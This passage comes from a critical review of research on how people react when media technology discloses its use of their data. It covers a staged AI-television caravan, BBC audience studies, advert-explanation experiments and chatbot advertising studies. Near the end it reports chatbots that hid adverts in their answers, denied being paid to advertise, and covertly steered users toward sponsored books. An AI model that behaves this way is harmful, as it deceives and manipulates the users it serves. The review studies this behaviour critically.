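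These findings don't show how the disclosures affected people's willingness to live with the room, because every group saw them. The reluctance might have come from the monitor, the questionnaire or opinions people already held, or partly from the publicity. Coulton and Gradinar (2018), in *Living Room of the Future*, invited the public to consider "how much technology knows about you and your loved ones", and Lancaster University's *What will the Living Room of the Future know about you?* asked whether the room would feel like an invasion of private life. The paper reports that most participants had wandered in, but according to the thesis, people had booked most of the slots in advance, so many may have read this publicity before they arrived. To isolate the effect of disclosure, the team would have needed to show some groups the same film without the monitor, lamp or receipt, then ask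 everyone the same questions.

A ten-minute visit also can't show whether people would stop noticing the monitor after a week or switch the system off after a month. Sailaja acknowledges that it is still unclear how such a room would fare in everyday life, and suggests observing people who live with the technology.

The team changed how the room disclosed its data use in a new version at Tate Modern in London in February 2019. An AI voice drew visitors' attention to the data they were generating as they watched, according to Imagination Lancaster's *Living Room of the Future at Tate Modern*. Viewers can listen to a voice without looking away from the picture, though it does compete with the soundtrack. Crabtree and colleagues later gave a voice a much larger part in an installation inside a caravan.

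## Experiencing the Future Mundane, a television that said it was profiling its viewers

The team behind the Living Room of the Future next wanted to bring out people's background expectancies, or unspoken assumptions, about television. Crabtree and colleagues point out that people have little to say about expectations they take for granted, so asking directly doesn't work well. The team instead built a television that would break some of its viewers' expectations. They took this approach from Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology in the 1950s.

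### Garfinkel and the flat tyre

Garfinkel told his students to start a conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insist that the other person explain ordinary remarks. A woman in one student's car pool mentioned that she had had a flat tyre on her way to work the day before. When the student asked what she meant, she looked stunned for a moment, then replied with some hostility, "A flat tyre is a flat tyre", and called the question crazy.

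Twenty-three students reported 25 of these conversations, which all went much the same way. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, reproduces several. In one, a man waved cheerfully and asked, "How are you?" The student asked whether he meant health, finances, schoolwork or peace of mind. The man went red in the face and said he had only been trying to be polite.

The students had broken a rule that people don't normally put into words. Garfinkel had earlier asked them to write down conversations with their partners, putting what each person said beside what they understood by it. The remarks were often vague. Listeners filled the gaps from what they knew of the speaker and of earlier conversations, or waited for a later remark to make things clear. People expect listeners to do this, and the woman in the car pool defended that expectation at once, although she would probably never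 have thought to mention it. Garfinkel concluded that people treat such expectations as moral rules and enforce them.

These *breaching experiments* have no control group, and Garfinkel described them only as aids to a "sluggish" imagination. They didn't always upset people. He told 67 students to offer shops much less than the asking price, and many were surprised to find that they could bargain and planned to do it again. A breach can therefore show that an expectation matters less than people assumed. Someone watching a television that openly profiled them might find that they didn't mind.

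Crabtree and colleagues use the milder cases to argue that a breach has to start from a familiar scene and call into question what everybody knows about how that scene works, but doesn't have to cause trouble. An earlier study, *Breaching the Future* (2019), had applied the method to automated homes by showing people deliberately provocative visions of them. It treats background expectancies as standards that people use both to make sense of something and to judge whether it is acceptable. If so, exposing these expectancies early could show why people would reject a technology before anyone has spent heavily on it.

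Watching television is a familiar activity, and viewers don't expect the set to monitor them. The team decided to break that expectation by making the profiling infrastructure visible. They reasoned that people would otherwise never see it, because nobody tells guests that there is AI in the living room, and only the account holder sees the privacy notice.

### Seven minutes in the caravan

*Experiencing mundane AI futures* (Pilling, Coulton and colleagues, 2022) describes a living room that the team fitted into a teardrop caravan with just over five square metres of floor. In contrast to Weiser's disappearing computers, the team wanted devices whose use of data visitors could see and understand, though without too much fuss. Up to three people sat on a sofa facing a large television, with a fan, some books and a potted plant nearby.

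Visitors first saw signs, one announcing that there was AI inside the caravan and another that there was facial recognition. The signs also said that the system would delete visitors' data after each showing but keep what it had learnt from them. A deck of cards on the shelf described the data used to train the AI.

Crabtree and colleagues published a transcript of the seven-minute introduction, pieced together from three audiences. After a countdown, a voice resembling HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, promised a personal experience that would protect visitors' privacy. It said it would collect data from sensors and from their answers, and would explain itself clearly so that this did "not feel creepy or intrusive". It then asked whether they ever worried about how other people used their data. Both visitors in the transcript said yes, and one added,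 "That's our business."

A cupboard under the television opened and a robotic arm came out, pointing a camera at one of the visitors. Her face appeared on the screen with a diagram of a face scan over it. She waved and said, "OK, my privacy has been compromised." The arm then turned to her companion, who protested, "Just you, not me!" The voice told them not to worry because the data never left the caravan. Then it claimed it could tell from a visitor's face that it was unpopular, and switched to several other voices before returning to the first.

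The claims became more personal. The voice concluded from the visitors' "generally agreeable features" that they consented to further profiling of their faces. One said no. The voice asked, "Yes?", the other visitor said yes, and the profiling continued. The voice mentioned a weakness for romantic stories, and one visitor cheerfully admitted to having it. Then the voice said it had compared a face profile with a health service database and found a medium to high risk of heart disease in the next ten years. When it recommended a walk, the visitors laughed and blamed a pizza.

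To withdraw consent at this point, they had to hold their thumbs up, which usually means yes, and they had to check the question with each other before answering. After a demonstration of the fan, the coloured lights and windows that could turn opaque, a printer produced a receipt for one of them to sign. Neither was keen to. One pointed out that it was the other's face. The other didn't want to sign "for that heart disease thing" but eventually did.

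Visitors then watched a short drama called *A Few Moments*. Captions at the bottom of the screen appeared when the room was supposedly collecting or using data, and the lights showed when devices were sending it. When wind blew the lead character's hair, the fan blew the visitors' hair too. The music and the ending supposedly depended on their profile, and at the end the printer listed how their data had shaped what they saw.

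Some of these claims contradict each other. If a face profile never leaves the caravan, nobody can compare it with a health service database unless the caravan contains a copy. The visitors in the transcript didn't raise this.

The team deliberately made the consent steps awkward. An earlier version, shown in Liverpool in August 2021, introduced each sensor but often allowed only a yes or no answer, to imitate how little choice most consent screens give. Anyone who said no would have been told to expect a lesser experience, or that they would miss the film but could leave through the gift shop. None of the 75 participants declined over the two days.

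Refusal was rare in that setting. If 4% of visitors were inclined to refuse and each decided alone, there would be only about a 5% chance of 75 people in a row agreeing. Pilling and colleagues suggest that the exhibition setting may explain the result, or that people find a voice beguiling. They didn't compare the voice with a written form, so the second explanation is a guess. The visitors had come to see the show and would have missed it if they refused, which is enough to explain why they agreed.

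### Operated by hand

The profiling in the 2023 caravan was fictional, with no facial recognition, no health database and no AI tailoring the film. Visitors heard that a machine was watching them, but several members of the research team stood outside, watched and listened through a camera and microphone in the front wall, and chose effects to suit what visitors said and did. Researchers call this a *Wizard of Oz* study, after the man behind the curtain in the story.

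The team didn't tell participants any of this during the visit or afterwards. An event page from Lancaster University presents the caravan as using facial recognition and "user profiles gathered from the internet", with a note that some of the products and services are fictional.

Visitors varied in how much they believed. Some thought the experience was staged or suspected that someone was behind the AI, and both people in the transcript thought the face scan was a looped recording. Others found the AI more human than any they had met. Crabtree and colleagues report that nobody took the experience to be merely fiction.

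Because visitors were left uninformed, one who half believed the heart disease warning went home without learning that it came from a script. The deception also affects how to interpret the praise for the caravan's openness. One visitor at Salford "really loved that receipt" for reporting an analysis of their mood, and wanted more detail. The caravan had not analysed anyone's mood, so this visitor, like one in Liverpool in 2018, was grateful for a false disclosure.

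### Expecting data collection, refusing the television

In 2023 the team parked the caravan near cafés at two places in England. They interviewed 30 people over three days in May at Media City in Salford, a major centre of television production, and another 20 over two days in June at the Bath Digital Festival, a community event about technology. Each interview lasted about 15 minutes and covered what people thought of the experience, whether they would want it at home and whether they would need to control it. Couples and groups of three answered together, so the participants' opinions weren't all independent.

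Every participant had a smartphone and many had smart speakers, but only a few had smart televisions. Participants took it for granted that companies were already collecting their data. "There is nothing that is not shared today," one said. Another thought Google overheard whatever people said. Participants believed people still cared about their data but had "given up the fight", and one called sharing it "part of the covenant we have now". Crabtree and colleagues describe this as a new social covenant, in which people must hand over data to take part in society.

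Yet the vast majority didn't want this television at home. One participant said that using personal data to personalise entertainment was "probably a step too far for me at the moment".

The participants could believe their data was already gone and still want to protect their living rooms without contradicting themselves. Their belief was about what companies do, and, as in the smart-TV survey by Malkin and colleagues, expecting something didn't mean approving of it.

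Refusing this television would also do more good than refusing most other devices. The viewer in the earlier example left ACR on because she expected her other devices to go on collecting data. But probably nothing else in her home reads her face while she watches a film, so turning down the caravan's television would avoid all the harm it would add. She would also give up nothing she already has, whereas without her phone she would lose maps, messages and banking. If she weighs the harm she would avoid against what she would lose, she can be resigned about the phone and still refuse the television.

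However, it's easy to refuse a product that isn't for sale. If a manufacturer added face-reading to a cheap television and turned it on during set-up, some of these participants might buy one and leave the feature on. The interviews recorded what people thought of the idea shortly after seeing it, which is useful but doesn't predict what they would buy.

Some of their objections concerned who would receive the data. One participant was happy to share data with devices that tailored the experience, but not with other companies. Another pointed out that a trustworthy company might sell itself and its data to an untrustworthy one. Participants were also uneasy about a machine that could watch them constantly and tell how they felt from their faces. One didn't want pornography viewing to influence suggestions on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Contextual integrity explains that case well,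 because the same person could be content with both services as long as information doesn't pass between them.

Other people objected to the adapted film itself, regardless of what happened to their data. They feared that software would narrow what they saw, make it harder to know what was true or take over choices they wanted to make themselves. One person liked discussing shows with other people, which is difficult if they have seen something different. Another worried that new equipment would break and be expensive to replace.

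### What visitors asked for

The interviews also produced a long list of requests. The table compares the main ones with what the caravan offered.

| What participants wanted | What the caravan gave them |
|---|---|
| A live view of what the system records, what it uses the data for and when data leaves the home | Captions and lights during the film |
| An explanation afterwards of what the software concluded and how it decided | A printed receipt |
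| Everything off at the start, with a separate choice for each source of data | Profiling that continued unless they objected |
| A "kill switch" that cuts the AI off from all their data | One chance to withdraw, by holding their thumbs up |
| A list of who has the data, with the power to withdraw access and delete it | A promise to keep the data in the room and purge it |
| Trusted outsiders who assess the service | None |

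The caravan partly met the first two requests, which concern seeing and understanding, but did very little to meet the others, which concern control. This fits the distinction Mortier and colleagues draw between legibility and agency, and participants evidently wanted both.

Participants didn't want to manage their data all evening, though. One was happy to set up a few presets, such as letting the television use the lights for atmosphere, and then stop making constant decisions. Another imagined the AI as a concierge who gets to know the customer and makes suggestions. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that AI should assist viewers within limits that the viewers set. They are less sure who should provide outside oversight, and mention public service broadcasters and media regulators as candidates.

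The exposed infrastructure unsettled people, but they then asked for more exposure. They were mostly uneasy about what the system appeared to be doing, and hiding the infrastructure again wouldn't have stopped it.

The disclosures also left out much of what participants most wanted to know. Participants learned that the camera had scanned their faces, but not how the system drew conclusions from the scans. One asked, "What did they see on my face to react like this?" Another expected to feel more comfortable with a clearer account of where decisions came from. Participants wanted live information so that they could decide what to allow, since they couldn't switch off a data source they didn't know about.

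People might share more data if they had more control over it. One participant said they would share more if they could tell a system to "forget everything about me", because each transaction would be over once it was done. This could appeal to a company that wanted more data, but the company would have to delete the old data and convince people that it had.

The interviews probably prompted some of these requests. The researchers asked, "Would you like to control what AI does with your data?" Most people would probably say yes, especially after a machine had treated their faces as consent. Participants had also just seen captions and a receipt, so it was natural to suggest better versions of both. The requests show which controls appeal to people when someone raises the subject. The more specific ones, such as separate opt-ins that start switched off, are more informative than a general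 wish for control.

### Whether visibility caused the discomfort

Crabtree and colleagues write that they deliberately provoked discomfort by exposing infrastructure that people normally don't see. The exposure may have caused the discomfort, but the study can't establish this because every participant went through the exposed version. No comparison group watched the same film in an ordinary-looking room.

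The script also did much more than make data use visible. The voice asked leading questions about privacy, ignored a refusal, diagnosed a disease and complained that visitors didn't like it. This behavior would make people uncomfortable even if no sensors were involved. Visitors may have been reacting mainly to the rudeness or the diagnosis, and hardly at all to the captions.

Four versions of the visit could separate these explanations. Two would use a bland script, in which the system only records which scenes people watched and uses this to choose an ending. The other two would keep the existing script's claims about faces and health. Within each pair, one group would see the data use announced as it happened, and the other would watch the film without announcements and read the same facts in a short description at the end. The interviewers would then ask everyone whether they would want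 the system at home.

If visibility itself unsettles people, live announcements should make them more reluctant even when the script is bland. If the content unsettles them, the face and health claims should put them off however they learn of them, and the live announcements should make little difference. Both could be true, and the experiment would then measure the size of each effect.

The researchers also gave no counts, so "the vast majority" could mean 35 people or 48. An exact count would show whether the minority who wanted the television was two people or fifteen. It wouldn't give a reliable estimate for British viewers in general, because the researchers recruited passers-by at a television production centre and a technology festival, some of whom worked in media or developed technology.

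Crabtree and colleagues have an answer to most of this. They say that a breaching experiment is not an experiment in the usual sense, and that the caravan was meant to demonstrate a method for drawing out expectations, not to measure an effect. They also chose to trace the reasons participants gave rather than sort the interviews into coded themes.

This is a reasonable defence for part of what they found. Garfinkel didn't need a control group to show that people expect listeners to fill in the gaps, because the woman's reply made it plain. Similarly, one participant's objection that friends would see different versions of a show is enough to show that some viewers expect a shared programme, which is useful to a designer who hadn't thought of it.

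But the paper also concludes that AI-driven media and the current market for data are "significant barriers" to people adopting adaptive television. That claim needs numbers showing how many people object and how strongly. The defence of the list of expectations doesn't cover it.

It is also unclear how many of the findings required a breach. People tell ordinary survey interviewers that they distrust companies and want more control over their data, so these are hardly unspoken assumptions. The expectations that everyone sees the same programme and that viewers choose what to watch are better examples of background expectancies. Tanya had already raised the shared programme in the Living Room of the Future, which had no robotic arm or mock consent. That gives some reason to think viewers would raise the same objection to a less provocative script.

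The best evidence of a breach may be in the transcript rather than the interviews. Garfinkel watched how people reacted when someone broke a rule and how they tried to put things right. In the caravan, visitors waved at their own faces, told the AI that they had been watching it too and tried to divert the camera to their companions. They mostly treated the intrusion as a joke and carried on. Their later refusals were much firmer, perhaps because reflection had made them more worried, or because people who laugh along with a show answer a researcher more seriously.

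### The BBC's workshops on generative AI

The BBC, whose research department worked on the caravan, also commissioned the research company Ipsos to study attitudes to generative AI. Ipsos put scenarios to 150 people in 15 workshops across Britain, the United States and Australia. According to Crabtree and colleagues' summary, participants saw benefits in using generative AI to filter content and make trailers, but were not ready for it to create and personalise programmes.

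Other accounts of the same research broadly agree. Jameson Armstrong, Nugent and colleagues report in *Embedding the audience* that people were more open to using generative AI to personalise media services than to produce news. IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters, adds that people were more relaxed about audio than video. They were somewhat comfortable with personalisation in video, but many felt that going further could weaken human connection and devalue artistic skill. According to TVBEurope's *UK audiences are ‘nervous’ about GenAI in the media*, audiences wanted humans in control and the media to be regulated.

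The workshop findings support one part of the caravan study. Participants in both made a similar distinction between choosing programmes and changing them, so reluctance about adapted programmes probably isn't just a reaction to the caravan's theatrics. Both groups also wanted people to stay in charge.

But they may have had different reasons. Workshop participants were thinking about software that writes, draws or speaks, and were worried about creative jobs. The caravan's film was ordinary footage with a choice of music and endings, so adapting it didn't require replacing an actor or writer. Someone could reject an AI-written drama and accept a human-made one with three endings, or the reverse. The published summaries also contain little about personal data, so they can't show whether people would mind the profiling behind a personalised trailer.

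Peter Archer, who led the BBC's work on generative AI, told IBC that the research was "not a roadmap for future development". It left out the views of writers, performers and production teams, and didn't cover whether the technology worked accurately.

### Later research

The Nottingham and Lancaster team appears to have finished its work on the caravan. The full study was published in the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* in March 2025, and Imagination Lancaster's *Journal paper on Design Fiction as a Breaching Experiment* (2025) calls it the project's likely final paper. By May 2026, Scopus listed seven citations of Crabtree and colleagues, though a citation may only mention the method. The team changed the caravan considerably between the 2021 and 2023 studies, as Imagination Lancaster's *Taking your research on the road* (2022) mentions in describing a showing in Manchester. The 75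 consents in Liverpool and the later reluctance therefore came from different versions.

Ipsos returned to the subject for the BBC in April and May 2025, with a survey of 2,000 British adults aged 16 to 75 and six online workshops. *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that 58% had used generative AI and 35% were using it weekly. It also reports that 58% said AI in media made them nervous. The earlier research reported that 65% of British adults were nervous about products and services that use AI, but that question wasn't limited to media, so the two figures don't show that people became calmer.

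Although people were familiar with AI, they still accepted some uses and resisted others. They strongly accepted AI-generated playlists and audio versions of written articles, but resisted cloned voices of presenters, AI-written scripts and programmes made entirely by AI. Seventy per cent preferred films driven by humans, and 78% preferred online news written by humans. Sixty-three per cent looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible for how they used it.

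They also wanted media companies to be open about where, why and how they use AI, and about who is accountable. The caravan's visitors asked for similar openness, but about their own data. A media company can use one label to tell every reader that AI helped to write an article, whereas the visitors wanted to know what a television had recorded about them, what it had inferred, and how to make it stop.

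## Experiments that tell people why they see an advert

Experiments on advertising have comparison groups, which the Living Room of the Future and the caravan lacked. Researchers show people the same advert, randomly vary what people are told about the data used to target it, and measure their interest in the product. Most of this work concerns websites, social media and chatbots, but television advertisers use similar profiles.

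### Which data people think an advert may use

Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, ran the most detailed series of experiments. They first listed 30 ways advertisers on Google and Facebook can use people's data, then asked 149 people how far they agreed that Facebook should show them adverts based on each, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("completely agree").

The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found four groups after dropping seven questions that fitted no clear pattern. People gave an average of 4.58 to data from Facebook itself, such as the pages they had liked, and 3.05 to data from other companies' websites. Facts they had stated on their profiles averaged 4.08, and facts Facebook had inferred averaged 3.11.

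Kim and colleagues attribute these preferences to everyday social norms, an explanation similar to contextual integrity. Someone may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight and still mind if one of them tells the other. She may also mind if a friend guesses, even correctly. But people rated even the sources they preferred close to 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale.

By these standards, much television advertising uses the wrong data. Advertisers infer that Dev has a small child, and they use data collected elsewhere, from his television, to target adverts on his phone.

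### Revealing the source

The next two studies tested whether an advert becomes less effective when people learn that it used data from a source they dislike. In Study 2, 449 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, spent about a minute browsing film titles. The titles appeared on the survey page for some and in a separate browser window for others. After a five-second pause, supposedly while the software chose an advert for them, everyone saw an advert for an invented bookshop, UBooks.com. One group saw no explanation, and the others read that the advert was based on products they had clicked on while browsing either "our website" or "a third-party website".

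In Study 3, 348 people filled in a short shopper profile and later saw an advert for an online art gallery. Some saw no explanation for the advert, while others were told it was based on information "that you stated about you" or "that we inferred about you".

In both studies, people rated their interest in visiting the shop's website and in buying from it on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

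| Study | No explanation | Preferred source | Disliked source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 3.87 | 3.56 (clicks on the same site) | 2.83 (clicks on another site) |
| Art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (stated facts) | 2.52 (inferred facts) |

Revealing the disliked source lowered interest in both studies. Revealing the preferred source made no statistically significant difference compared with saying nothing. Everyone in a study saw the same advert, so the explanation they were given must have caused the drop in interest. When the researchers asked separate groups how well such adverts would fit their needs, the answers were about the same for either source, so the drop probably didn't happen because people expected an advert from a disliked source to suit them less.

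Press reports turned these results into percentages. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that people who learned of tracking across the internet were "24 per cent less likely to visit the advertiser", and that people were 17% less interested when the advert used inferences. The paper's averages produce these figures only if people told of the disliked source are compared with the other two groups combined. Compared with people given no explanation, their ratings were 27% and 15% lower. These are differences in average ratings, so they don't mean that 24% fewer people would visit. The percentages also depend on where the rating scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the 27% fall would have been 36%.

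A better measure is the standard deviation, which describes how much individual answers vary. Interest fell by about 0.6 standard deviations in the bookshop study and 0.3 in the gallery study. If we picked one person at random from the group with no explanation and one from the group that read about the disliked source, the first would be more interested roughly 66% of the time in the bookshop study and 58% in the gallery study, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. That is a noticeable effect for a one-sentence explanation, though plenty of people evidently weren't put off.

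### Privacy against personalisation

Kim and colleagues think that an advert based on someone's data makes that person think both that it may suit them and that a company has been watching them. They also think that revealing a disliked source makes the second thought matter more. To test this, they asked people which mattered more in judging the advert, on a ten-point scale from personalisation to privacy. In the bookshop study, people who read about tracking on another website averaged 7.47, and those who read about tracking on the same site averaged 6.75.

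A mediation analysis estimates how much of the fall in interest came through the rise in privacy concern. It multiplies that rise, 0.72 points, by the fall in interest associated with each extra point of concern. The published result is 0.17, which implies a fall of about 0.24 per point. Interest differed by 0.73 between these two groups, so privacy concern accounted for less than a quarter of the difference.

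Even that figure is doubtful. The paper prints the same estimate and standard error for three studies with different people and adverts, so some of these numbers are probably copying errors. The researchers also didn't randomly vary how much people cared about privacy, so someone who disliked the advert for another reason might have chosen privacy on the scale to justify it. And because the question set privacy against personalisation, anyone who wanted both couldn't say so.

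Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015), in *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, propose a more emotional explanation. They distinguish overt collection, when a company tells people it is gathering their data, from covert collection, when people find out only because an advert contains too much information about them. In their experiments, a more personalised advert made people more willing to click if the company had collected their data overtly, but not if it had done so covertly. The researchers attribute the difference to a feeling of vulnerability, a sudden sense of lost control, rather than to a weighing of drawbacks and benefits.

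On this account, an advert can itself reveal profiling. When the American clothing retailer Urban Outfitters personalised its website by gender, customers immediately noticed and complained, and it soon stopped. Goldfarb and Tucker (2010), in *Online Display Advertising*, had found something similar in a large field experiment. Matching an advert to a website's content raised people's intention to buy, and so did making the advert more obtrusive, but doing both did not work. People who see an advert that is both conspicuous and closely matched may wonder how they were targeted.

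### When an explanation helps

Revealing a source people approve of didn't help the bookshop or the gallery, but Kim and her co-authors suspected it might help on a site people trusted. In Study 4, people with Facebook accounts rated their trust in the company, opened the explanation for the first advert in their own feed, and recorded which kinds of data it mentioned. Each preferred source added a point to the explanation's score and each disliked source took one away. Among the 414 people who completed this correctly, each extra point was associated with 0.31 more interest in the product. This held only for people whose trust was above 3.56 out of 7.

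This study was not a randomised experiment, because everyone saw a different advert. A shop that uses only Facebook likes may differ in many ways from one that tracks visitors to its website. Everyone also read an explanation, so the study can't show whether trusting users would have been less interested without one.

For two weeks in spring 2017, the researchers ran field tests on two sites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. They compared titles with and without an explanation above a list of suggested products. On the first site, 9,079 users saw either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". With the longer title, the click rate rose from 9% to 10%, and people spent more time and money on the suggested products. On the second site, 1,862 users saw either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". The longer title raised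 the click rate from 8% to 12%, but spending didn't change significantly.

These results come from real customers' choices, which makes them more persuasive than ratings of an invented bookshop. They don't show that trust made the difference, because the researchers didn't vary it. Neither site told users that it had used a source of data they dislike, so the tests don't show that a trusted company could do so safely. The second title may have been inaccurate, because the paper describes the suggestions on these sites as tailored to users' behaviour, which people don't usually think of as something they have "shared".

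Telling people why they see an advert can also make the product more appealing. Christopher Summers and colleagues told people that an advert was targeted based on their online activity, and their intention to buy rose by 17%, according to *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*. This happened only when the targeting was real and people thought it accurate. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, adds that the participants were undergraduates and that the adverts changed how they saw themselves. If an advert for a challenging novel implies that someone is a sophisticated reader, they may like the novel more without forming any view of the tracking.

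### Feeling in control

Companies can also offer privacy controls. Tucker (2014), in *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, studied a charity's adverts on Facebook. The charity randomly varied whether an advert mentioned a celebrity or college from the user's profile or used generic text. Halfway through the study, Facebook responded to criticism in the press by making its privacy controls easier to use. It also reduced the information users had to display and let them limit how third parties used identifiable data.

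Tucker found that users were twice as likely to click on personalised adverts after Facebook gave them more control over their personal information, even though Facebook did not change how advertisers used anonymous data to target people.

People seem to have minded the personal wording less once they felt more in control. Some of that control was real, but the adverts they now clicked on used their data as before, and a company could gain as much from a control that did very little. Facebook introduced all the changes at once and for everyone, so the study can't show which of them mattered or rule out the effect of some other event at the same time. The results for generic adverts make another event a less likely explanation, because most outside events should have affected both kinds of advert.

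Aguirre and colleagues also found that an icon telling people how companies collected and used their information reduced the harm from covert collection, as did placing the advert on a website they trusted. The trusted website made people more willing to click even though it told them nothing about the data.

### Buying is not accepting

Advertisers want to know whether an explanation sells more books, but sales don't measure whether people accept the profiling. Someone who resents the tracking may still buy a book because it is cheap, and someone who doesn't object to it may ignore the shop because they already have too many books.

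In the bookshop study, the people who read no explanation were the most interested in buying, although their lead over those who read about tracking on the same site could have been due to chance. Purchase interest doesn't measure acceptance of profiling, because people can't accept profiling they haven't been told about. Those who did read about the tracking couldn't turn it off and could only ignore UBooks.com.

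A fall in interest is useful evidence that people object, because they were reacting to a particular practice and had nothing to gain by pretending. A rise is much weaker evidence that they accept the practice, since it may mean that they expect the product to suit them, trust the site or feel flattered.

The results also give companies a reason to disclose selectively. A shop could write "based on your clicks on our site" beside a suggestion that also used data from a broker. The statement would be true, but it would omit the source more likely to bother the customer. Kim and colleagues warn that companies could mislead people by offering a feeling of control instead of meaningful control, and that more trust could make people careless with their data.

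### What real explanations leave out

In the experiments, the explanation appeared beside the advert and named one source of data, but on Facebook people have to open a menu and ask why they are seeing an advert. In *Personalized Advertising and Privacy Are Not at Odds* (2020), Facebook argues that "with the right controls" it can respect privacy and keep the value of personalised advertising. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested how well Facebook's explanations and one of its controls work.

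The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users and collected 3,868 adverts from them in three rounds about a week apart. After the first round, they asked a random half to tell Facebook they wanted to "see less" of either parenting or body weight control. Facebook promises users who do this that they "won't get as many ads about that topic". Of the participants, 74 used the setting. The table gives the average share of adverts related to the topic, with partly related adverts counted as half.

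| Topic | Group | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Chose "see less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control | Chose "see less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control | Did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Between rounds, the researchers had asked participants who saw no related adverts to visit websites such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which probably explains much of the increase. People who chose "see less" did better than the others on both topics, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With only 74 users, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does show that the setting doesn't come close to removing a topic, which matters to people who use it because the adverts distress them. Earlier research cited in the paper describes women who couldn't escape adverts about pregnancy and children and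 relived a trauma each time they saw one.

Facebook's explanations were also poor. Castleman and Korolova looked at adverts for things available in only one area, such as houses for sale or local events. For 67% of these adverts, Facebook gave only generic reasons, such as the advertiser wanting to reach adults in the United States.

Castleman and Korolova hypothesise that Facebook's newer targeting software may be responsible, though they couldn't see which adverts used it. In the past, an advertiser might have asked for people interested in pizza, and Facebook could repeat that request as the explanation. Now the advertiser can let an AI system choose the audience based on people's past behaviour and the behaviour of similar users. Repeating the advertiser's request would then explain almost nothing about why a particular person saw the advert.

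A generic explanation mentions neither tracking on other sites nor inferences, so it is unlikely to put people off the way the explanations in the experiments did. It also doesn't help them decide what to change. Castleman and Korolova cite several studies in which users said that accurate explanations mattered to their sense of control, including one by Wei and colleagues (2020) in which 231 Twitter users looked at their own targeting data.

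Some advertising companies show people data they can't interpret. In *Your Hashed IP Address*, Urban, Degeling and colleagues examined the tools and replies that 22 companies used to give people access to their data in 2019. Only three met the requirements identified in earlier research, such as showing people's assumed interests, their demographic details and where companies had tracked them. Some companies sent technical files with entries such as "companyB_Usersync_Global". In a survey of 490 people about three common formats for presenting the data, many didn't know what to learn from it and doubted its accuracy. Industry specialists told the researchers that few people asked for their data, and that companies sometimes couldn't link what they held to an individual.

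*Bridging the Transparency Gap*, by Zilbershtein, Barile and colleagues, describes a study of adverts on a video-on-demand service that the Dutch broadcaster RTL helped to run. Three groups of 288 people wrote, revised and rated explanations of why an invented viewer had received an advert. The explanations could mention details such as the viewer's age, gender, favourite genres and viewing times. About 79% of the raters said they understood why the viewer had received the advert, but they saw no advert and could not check the reason.

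Some participants didn't want explanations to include demographic details, even though they knew the service used them. One thought it "somewhat unsettling that the ad mentions age and gender". Yet most people in the three-country survey by Kozyreva and her co-authors would let companies use both. Research by Friedman and Toubia, described in UCLA Anderson Review, may explain the difference. People often take demographic targeting as stereotyping, especially when the trait seems irrelevant to the product, and are more receptive when the advert gives a reason. A viewer may not mind a service knowing she is 52 but still dislike reading that this is why she is seeing an advert for a cruise.

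### Adverts inside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can put an advert into the sentence that answers someone's question. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was testing adverts in ChatGPT (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). Academics had already built their own chatbot with adverts.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, then worked a relevant product into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to one of three versions: one without adverts, one with unlabelled adverts, and one with a "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advert. The link opened a window showing the products and the user's profile. People spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, and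 didn't know the study was about advertising.

With the better of the study's two language models, people rated answers with hidden adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts. Some had mistaken the product links for references. People who had the "Sponsored" link trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive, although about half of them never noticed the link. Only four people clicked on it, and one of them found it "creepy that the chatbot stored all this data on me", including character traits.

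About 18 people asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to remove them. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Tang and colleagues conclude that people should be able to get explanations and change their settings by asking in the chat, but this would help only if the chatbot answered honestly.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, without using anyone's profile. The table shows how many people chose a sponsored book, and how well people could identify the books the software had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for detection.

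| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. Even a 12-point fall would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

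Labels may do little because they mark the sponsored book without showing that the chatbot has talked down four others. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly.

Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books the software had promoted, and offered the choice again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points. The fall was as large among people who had seen the labels as among those who hadn't, so people evidently hadn't learned from the labels what they later found important.

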